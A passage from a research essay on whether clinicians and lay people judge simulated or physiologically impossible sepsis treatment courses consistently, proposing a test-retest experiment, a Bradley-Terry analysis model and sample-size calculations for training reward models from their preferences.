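| Mandyam and colleagues, *CANDOR* | Potassium doses for real patients | A language model |
| Xiang and colleagues | Synthetic clinical data | Simulation |
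| Xiang and colleagues | Education data | Language models |

Cost is one reason to avoid using clinicians as annotators. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with five language models that predicted a patient's potassium or sodium level after a dose other than the one given. The researchers first tested the models on doses that patients had received, comparing the predictions with laboratory results. In most cases, adding annotations improved the estimates at first but eventually stopped helping.

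### How far intensive-care physicians agree

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes little consensus on the best treatment for sepsis. If physicians also disagree about an impossible course of treatment, this is weak evidence that the impossibility is the reason, unless they agree more about possible courses.

Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues surveyed 550 US critical care clinicians, most of them physicians, for *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management* (2024). Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with sepsis and low blood pressure and decided whether to give more fluid, start a drug to raise blood pressure, do both or do neither. The researchers randomly varied details such as blood pressure and the fluid already given. The chances of agreement in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

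| Fluid already given | Would give more fluid | Chance that two clinicians agree | Would start a blood-pressure drug | Chance that two clinicians agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 82.5% | 71% | 55.0% | 51% |
| 2 litres | 60.8% | 52% | 78.1% | 66% |
| 5 litres | 17.5% | 71% | 92.7% | 86% |

The percentages average over patients who differed in other ways, so two clinicians with an identical case would agree somewhat more often. But agreement about fluid after 2 litres is still close to chance. The patient in Course 1 and Course 2 has had 2.1 litres, so an even split between those courses would not be surprising, even if both were real.

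Most clinicians changed their decision about giving fluid with the details of the case. Of the 498 who completed all six fluid cases, 4.4% gave fluid every time and 1.8% never did. The survey wasn't designed to repeat cases, so its results can't separate firm differences of opinion from guesses.

In the study, about 95% of those who rated the cases found them at least somewhat realistic, yet 189 clinicians used the comment boxes to ask for more information, most often the patient's weight or an ultrasound scan. Clinicians evidently know what is missing, but one who imagines a heavy patient may give a different answer about the same course than one who imagines a light patient. The 550 participants were only 4.9% of those invited, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

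Clinicians can disagree as much about when to treat as about which treatment to give. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, fewer than 40% of clinicians started antibiotics at first, but by the third day of one case all of them had. A query that shows only the first hours of a case would record a disagreement that a longer query might not.

Physicians agree much more about which treatments are dangerous than about which dose to give. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used six simulated sepsis patients with safe and unsafe treatment recommendations. In a pilot, other doctors showed 93% agreement with the researchers' safety ratings. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports wide variation in the doses physicians chose for six patients, even though they all had the same information. The two labellers of the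 racing game showed the same pattern.

Physicians also readily revise their first answers. In the same dosing study, they changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing an AI system's recommendation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for sepsis patients on paper. Seeing an AI system's dose shifted their prescriptions significantly, but seeing other doctors' doses did not. Changing an answer can be sensible after getting new information, so these results do not measure how often a physician would repeat an answer to the same question.

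Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six hard decisions along with imperfect AI advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although following every recommendation would have scored only 31.8%. With a less prescriptive form of advice, physicians chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Physicians can thus reject poor suggestions, which is some evidence that they would not accept whatever a simulator shows them. But their choices also depended on the form of the advice, so two ways of displaying the same simulated course might produce different preferences.

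Expert judgments are also slow. The 86 doctors took about 83 seconds per case, roughly ten times as long as a labeller needed for a pair of clips from the racing game. The experiments with clinicians were not designed to compare them with lay people.

### Answers on paper and treatment in practice

A physician might treat a real patient differently from one described on a screen. Researchers have tested this with *clinical vignettes*, short written descriptions of patients, like those in the survey by Munroe and colleagues. They usually compare physicians' answers to the vignettes with how physicians treat a *standardized patient*, an actor trained to present the same symptoms to every physician.

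According to *Vignette Research Methodology*, Peabody and colleagues used standardized patients in adult outpatient care in studies from 2000 and 2004, and found that vignettes reflected the quality of care more closely than chart reviews did. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries*, which itself relied on vignettes, also describes them as correlating well with actual practice.

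This supports asking physicians about patients who do not exist, but only for certain purposes. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* points out that earlier research had validated vignettes for tasks such as screening and diagnosis, but not for complex management, which would include managing two days of septic shock.

People can also make different decisions on paper and in practice even when the overall quality is similar. Suppose a physician takes 70% of the recommended steps on paper and 70% in practice. If the two sets of steps were unrelated, her answer on paper would match her behaviour for only 58% of the steps. An algorithm that learns from individual choices needs those choices to match, as well as the overall score.

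Clinicians can recognize a patient's condition and still choose the wrong treatment. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, actors presenting symptoms of diabetes visited clinicians in rural China. About 80% of the diagnoses were diabetes, but only 34% of the treatment plans were fully correct. Similarly, a physician may understand every state in a simulated course but judge poorly how it should continue.

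Quality scores also need a right answer, such as a list of recommended steps, and the choice between Course 1 and Course 2 has none.

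## How an experiment with domain experts could test reliability

An experiment on sepsis treatment could measure how experts judge courses that never happened and courses that could not happen. Nobody has run the experiment proposed below, and its effect sizes are assumptions for planning.

Intensive-care physicians, physicians from other specialties and lay people compare pairs of 48-hour sepsis courses in two sessions two weeks apart. The physicians from other specialties know medicine but rarely manage septic shock, so including them helps separate the effect of medical training from that of experience with such patients. The experiment mainly tests whether people repeat their answers less often when the courses could not have happened, but it also measures whether they judge such courses more harshly.

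### Four kinds of course

| Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Recorded | A past stay in intensive care |
| Simulated, low uncertainty | A learned dynamics model, where the records contain many similar patients |
| Simulated, high uncertainty | The same model, where the records contain few similar patients |
| Edited | A recorded stay to which researchers add a step that breaks a physiological limit |

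To measure uncertainty, researchers can train several dynamics models, as Pace and colleagues do, and find the largest distance between any two models' predictions. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If one model gives a patient a 70% chance of reaching a pressure above 65 in the next block and another gives 40%, the probabilities of reaching it and of not reaching it each differ by 0.3, so the distance is 0.6. A low-uncertainty course might stay below 0.2 at every step, and a high-uncertainty course might exceed 0.6 at least once.

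A panel of intensive-care physicians who do not take part in the experiment decides whether each course could occur, because a high distance does not make a course infeasible and models that share a mistake can agree on an impossible step. The researchers drop any course the panel disagrees about. The panel also approves the edits, such as the ten-minute fall in lactate.

Participants can also recognize simulated courses by unrealistic features such as their length. *Sepsis World Model* (2019) reports that policies trained in a simulator learned from hospital records clustered around one action and produced very short episodes. Changing the reward made the actions less extreme, but the episode lengths still looked unrealistic. All courses in the experiment should therefore last 48 hours and appear in the same format. If an edited course contains an extra reading ten minutes after another,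 some of the other courses need an extra reading too, or participants will learn to recognize edits by the layout.

### Pairs with the same contrast

Since people repeat fewer of their answers when two options are nearly equal, the possible and impossible pairs need the same difference in outcome.

The researchers start with 80 recorded pairs and build three counterparts for each. Suppose the patients in a recorded pair differ as in Course 1 and Course 2, where one has low blood pressure for eight hours longer, receives three more litres of fluid and spends eight fewer hours on norepinephrine. A simulated counterpart must show about the same three differences. For the edited counterpart, the researchers add the same impossible step to both recorded courses, so the contrast between them stays the same.

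Each participant sees 20 pairs of each kind but only one version of any pair. Four lists rotate the versions, so every pair appears in all four versions across participants. If someone drops out, a new participant receives the same list. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this kind of replacement in some of their experiments to keep the pairs identical across groups.

Another 20 pairs mix a recorded course with an edited one. An edit that improves the patient's condition would also change the contrast between the two courses, so the researchers use a detour in which lactate drops from 4.5 to 2 and returns to 4.5 within ten minutes. Every other reading stays as recorded. Half of the participants see the detour in the better course, and the other half see it in the worse one.

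### Checks in the two sessions

The second session repeats these 100 pairs with the sides swapped and harmless details changed, such as the patient's age by a year. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, review what happened when health researchers repeated choices between two options:

| Study reviewed | Time between tests | Matching answers |
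|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues, 2000 | Immediately, then two weeks | 86% both times |
| Ryan and colleagues, 2006 | 11 to 60 days | 82% |
| Skjoldborg and colleagues, 2009 | Four months | 76% and 87% |

In their own survey about wind farms, Liebe and colleagues found that 59% of answers matched after eleven months, with three options to choose from. People's circumstances and attitudes may change over such a long gap. Over a short gap, people may remember their earlier answers, though memory doesn't seem to have helped much in the study by Bryan and colleagues, where answers matched no less often after two weeks than when the questions were repeated immediately. Impossible trajectories may still be easier to remember, which could hide a real fall in consistency.

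The first session also includes eight pairs with a plainly better option, two of each kind. In each pair, both patients receive the same treatment, but one recovers sooner. Like Tervonen and colleagues, the researchers compare the number of mistakes with the number the fitted model predicts. The model can predict too many mistakes. In *Treatment preferences of adults and adolescents with alopecia areata*, 89% of adults chose the better option, although the model predicted only 72%. The mistakes on recorded pairs are therefore a useful second benchmark.

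The researchers should not exclude people for such mistakes. Tervonen and colleagues point out that exclusion could remove people with weaker numeracy and make the sample less representative. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, recommend treating failed checks as unexpected answers that need further inquiry. After the second session, researchers could ask participants to explain their unexpected answers.

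Twelve of the 20 pairs of each kind form four sets of three courses. Participants compare every course in a set with the other two, which can reveal circular triads, or cycles, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Researchers seldom test for cycles. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* collected results from 55 surveys, of which three included such a test. Cycles are a poor measure of random error. If neighbouring courses differ by 1.2, about 10% of the sets should produce a cycle, and a 27% drop in consistency would raise this only to 15%. Detecting that change would take about 700 sets of each kind.

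The direction of the cycles is more informative. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A exactly as often as the reverse, whatever the returns are, because the differences in return around the cycle add up to zero. This holds even with a constant penalty for impossible courses. If most cycles run in one direction, people are judging a course differently depending on what it is paired with. To test this for impossible steps, some of the mixed pairs should also form sets of three.

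Participants can answer "cannot judge", but the screen then asks which course they would choose if they had to. Researchers can then calculate repeat agreement with and without those pairs, so nobody gains a high score by skipping the hardest ones. People may also use such options more when they see a question again. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, the share choosing neither programme rose from 3.9% to 7.9% when the question was repeated, but in *End-of-life practices in Danish ICUs*, an average of only 5% of answers moved to or from "do not know" on a retest. A rise in "cannot judge" answers on edited pairs is therefore not very informative unless it exceeds the rise on recorded pairs.

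At the end of the second session, participants see a sample of courses, one at a time, and say whether each could occur in a real patient. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for errors. The sample has to include recorded courses, because some participants will reject those too. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, asked physicians to rate the realism of five invented sepsis cases, and 3.4% of the ratings were "poorly realistic" or "not realistic at all".

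### An arm with instructions

Before the first session, a randomly chosen half of each group receives an instruction to treat every reading as accurate and judge each course as if it had happened. The other half receives no guidance on impossible steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that wording and training can change how people compare trajectories, so the instruction may well have an effect. They also cite research in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train a learning system. Both halves should therefore hear the same explanation of how their answers will be used.

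Guidance to participants can have unwanted effects. *Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) studied 626 patients with heart failure who chose between two implanted devices and no device. In a practice question, both devices carried risks and offered no benefit, yet 340 patients chose one. Half of those 340 then saw a message pointing out the problem, and 71% of that half still chose a device. In later questions, where the devices did offer benefits, the message made people more likely to refuse them and made their choices 25% less consistent.

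For this reason, participants get no feedback on the check questions. Recorded pairs also test the instruction itself. They contain no impossible steps, so the instruction should not change answers about them. If it changes how physicians weigh fluid against blood pressure in recorded courses, it affects more than how they interpret impossible steps.

### The analysis model

The model adds two quantities to the Bradley-Terry formula:

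P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β(R₁ − R₂) + b(f₁ − f₂))

R is the return of a course, and f is 1 if the panel judged that the course could occur and 0 if not. β measures how strongly answers follow the difference in returns. b is the bonus that people give a course for being possible, and only mixed pairs can reveal it.

The researchers estimate β for each group and each kind of pair, and b for each group. Genie and colleagues used a similar model, which multiplies all the preference weights by a factor that depends on whether a person received feedback. β may also change between sessions. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* estimated such factors for two groups of patients in two sessions three months apart. One group's factor fell from 2.5 to 0.3, and the other's rose from 0.4 to 2.5. The researchers therefore need separate estimates for each session, with confidence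 intervals.

The researchers cannot estimate β and R separately from the answers alone. If 88% of people choose the better course, the returns may differ by 2 with β at 1, or by 4 with β at 0.5. The researchers therefore set β to 1 for recorded pairs in each group. They fit R to the answers on those pairs as a weighted sum of a few features, such as hours of low pressure, litres of fluid and final lactate, then keep the weights fixed for all other pairs. A β of 0.7 on edited pairs means answers follow the group's own values 70% as strongly as they do on recorded pairs.

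The researchers must fit R to the answers about recorded pairs alone, because only those pairs certainly show real patients, whom a policy would treat. If they fitted R to all the answers at once, and physicians disliked edited courses in which lactate falls within minutes, R might give a fast fall in lactate a low score, and the estimate of b would be too small.

A low β can mean that people guess more on edited pairs or that they apply different values to them, and repeat agreement helps to tell which. If β falls to 0.7 but people repeat their answers as often as they do for real pairs, they have a stable way of judging edited courses that differs from how they judge real ones. Liebe and colleagues had a similar problem in their wind-farm survey, where preference weights differed between the test and retest even after they allowed for a change in random error.

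### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the returns in every pair differ by 2.4, so that about 92% of answers about recorded pairs favour the better course. The table shows the share of answers that favour the better course under three ways of reacting to an impossible step. The values of β and b are illustrative, and the β shown applies to any pair that contains an edited course.

| Reaction | Both recorded | Both edited | Mixed, better course recorded | Mixed, better course edited |
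|---|---|---|---|---|
| People set the step aside (β = 1, b = 0) | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| People mark the course down (β = 1, b = 2) | 92% | 92% | 99% | 60% |
| People become confused (β = 0.5, b = 0) | 92% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

If expertise helps physicians fill in what is missing, intensive-care physicians' results should resemble the first row and lay people's the third. If experts cannot ignore violations, intensive-care physicians' results should resemble the second row, while those of lay people, who may not notice the violations, should be closer to the first. Results for physicians from other specialties would probably fall in between. The instruction should move people's results from the second row towards the first if they can follow it.

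Pairs that mix a recorded course with an edited one should include some where the better course is edited and some where the worse one is. In the second row, when the better course is edited, people weigh its better outcome against its impossible step. The two nearly balance, so people repeat only 52% of their answers, about as many as if they were guessing. The same people repeat 98% of their answers when the better course is the recorded one.

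The simulated pairs show whether impossibility itself matters. If β drops for high-uncertainty courses that the panel considers possible, unfamiliarity alone may make answers less consistent. If β drops only for edited pairs, the impossible step is the more likely cause.

### How many participants

The main test compares repeat agreement on recorded and edited pairs. It is meant to detect a fall from an assumed 85% for recorded pairs, which is close to the figure from Bryan and colleagues, to 75% for edited pairs. When all pairs have the same gap, this fall corresponds to a 27% drop in β, about as large as the drop Genie and colleagues found after feedback.

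For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, the number of repeated pairs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 250

This assumes that repeated pairs are independent, but some physicians are more consistent than others, so 20 pairs from one physician provide less information than one pair from each of 20 physicians. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's results are. If it is 0.05, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 480 pairs, or 25 physicians.

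The study by Bryan and colleagues gives some support for an intraclass correlation of 0.05, although its participants were students rather than physicians. If every participant had been 86% likely to repeat each answer, about 16% would have repeated all 12, but 22% did. An intraclass correlation between 0.03 and 0.04 would explain the difference.

Asking each physician for fewer answers takes less of their time but requires more physicians. The full schedule has 108 comparisons in the first session and 120 in the second, including 20 new recorded pairs. The table scales the whole schedule up or down, at an assumed 83 seconds per comparison, which is how long intensive-care doctors took per case in an earlier prescribing study.

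| Repeated pairs of each kind per physician | Total needed per condition | Physicians | Time per physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 60 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 10 | 360 | 36 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 | 480 | 25 | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| 40 | 730 | 19 | 10 hours 30 minutes |

These figures are slightly conservative, because each physician judges both recorded and edited pairs, so her general level of consistency partly cancels out when the two are compared. Other assumptions could be too optimistic. If physicians repeated only 70% of their answers about recorded pairs, detecting a fall to 60% for edited pairs would take 35 physicians with 20 pairs each.

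Comparing groups also takes more people. Showing that agreement falls by 10 points among intensive-care physicians but not at all among lay people requires about 44 participants in each group. All these numbers are for one arm, so testing the instruction equally well would require twice as many participants.

### Whether the answers train a useful reward model

An algorithm might learn what physicians value even from inconsistent answers. To test this, researchers train four reward models, one on the answers about each kind of pair, and a fifth model on the mixed pairs. Each model then predicts which course the physicians prefer in each of the 20 new recorded pairs from the second session.

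Tan and colleagues gave more weight to pairs with larger score differences and to stays more relevant to sepsis decisions when they fitted their reward model. This test should weight every answer equally, because unequal weights could make one kind of answer look more useful than another. The models should also start with the same few features as R, because 25 physicians provide only 500 first-session answers of each kind, too few for a large neural network with 48 inputs.

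Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly split their answers into training sets of various sizes, ten times over. Doing the same here would show how many answers about edited courses are as useful for training as 100 answers about recorded ones. An algorithm designer could weigh that number against the savings from generated queries.

If physicians give the same answer 85% of the time when a question is repeated, even a perfect model of their values could predict only about 92% of their answers, because the remaining variation is random. If two models make different predictions for 15% of the answers, and one is right twice as often as the other in those cases, their accuracy differs by 5 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 470 answers, slightly fewer than 25 physicians would provide, before allowing for clustering.

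Researchers would fit the reward model to the mixed pairs twice, with and without the term b(f₁ − f₂). If the term improves predictions about recorded pairs, an algorithm could include impossible courses in its queries and correct for people's dislike of them. In practice, there would be no panel to decide which courses are impossible, but the algorithm could use the disagreement among its dynamics models instead. The experiment would show how closely that disagreement matches the panel's decisions.

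### Objections

The experiment can measure repeat agreement, the bonus for possible courses and the accuracy of predictions about recorded pairs, even though nobody knows the right answers. But it can't show whether physicians judge correctly. The recorded pairs only show what physicians prefer on a screen, so a physician who always favours the smoother chart would still pass every test.

Agreement between physicians can't substitute for right answers either. Rhee and colleagues asked 94 physicians, most of them critical care specialists, to classify the five invented cases. In a case of unmistakable septic shock, 95.7% agreed, but across all five cases kappa was only 0.29. It was no higher among physicians who felt strongly confident about the definitions of sepsis. The main test therefore compares each physician's answers with her own other answers.

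Another objection is that hand-made edits are artificial. A learned model is more likely to produce small, repeated errors than a single dramatic one, and physicians might dismiss an obvious edit as a faulty reading. The high-uncertainty courses partly help with this problem because they contain errors a model actually makes, but they also differ from recorded courses in ways the researchers do not control. The finding is much more convincing if β falls on both edited and high-uncertainty pairs than if it falls only on edited pairs. Some edits could also copy known simulator errors, as long as the panel agrees that the edited courses are impossible.

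Lay people may be unable to read a sepsis chart. If they repeat only 55% of their answers about recorded pairs, that rate can fall almost no further on edited pairs, so the lack of a drop would not show that impossible steps don't affect them. They need training and a display in plain language, and the physicians should see the same display. If lay people in a pilot still repeat only about 50% of their answers about recorded pairs, the comparison with experts should not go ahead.

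Finally, intensive-care physicians are hard to recruit. Rhee and colleagues contacted about 575 physicians to obtain 94 complete surveys, and offered a $15 gift card for judging five cases. In Skjoldborg and colleagues' study, 81% of participants returned for a second interview. At those rates, researchers would need to contact about 380 physicians and enroll about 62 to finish with 25 in each of two arms. A session of two hours or more would probably attract fewer people unless it paid much better.

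Researchers could reduce the waste by testing the materials on lay people and other physicians first. They could also run a pilot with ten intensive-care physicians. With 20 pairs of each kind per physician, the pilot could reliably detect only a large fall, from 85% to about 69%. But researchers could use it to estimate the baseline and the intraclass correlation, which they would need to plan the full study.

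### A version with a robot

Using a robot arm that carries objects across a table would avoid some of these problems. The experts would be people who operate such arms for a living. The recorded clips would come from past runs, and the simulated ones from a learned dynamics model. In the edited clips, the gripper might pass through the table, or the arm might move faster than its motors allow.

Researchers could test whether a clip is feasible by sending its commands to the real arm. If the arm follows the path shown, the clip is feasible. If it stops at the table, the researchers learn what the commands actually do, and can check whether participants judged that outcome or the one on the screen.

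When both trajectories in a pair are feasible, the arm could also perform them in front of the participant, who would then choose again. If participants changed 15% of the choices they had made from recorded clips and 30% of those they had made from simulated clips, that would suggest that simulated clips are a poorer guide to what people want from the real robot. Researchers could also give the choice consequences, for example by having the arm bring the participant a cup of coffee along the chosen path. They couldn't run this test on the impossible clips, but they could use a participant's answers about those clips to predict which real movements the participant prefers.

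The robot version would be much faster. If each pair of clips took about eight seconds, as in the racing game, the 228 comparisons would take about half an hour, plus the time for the arm to move. But operators get much faster feedback than physicians, so consistent answers from operators would not show that physicians can judge an impossible course of sepsis.
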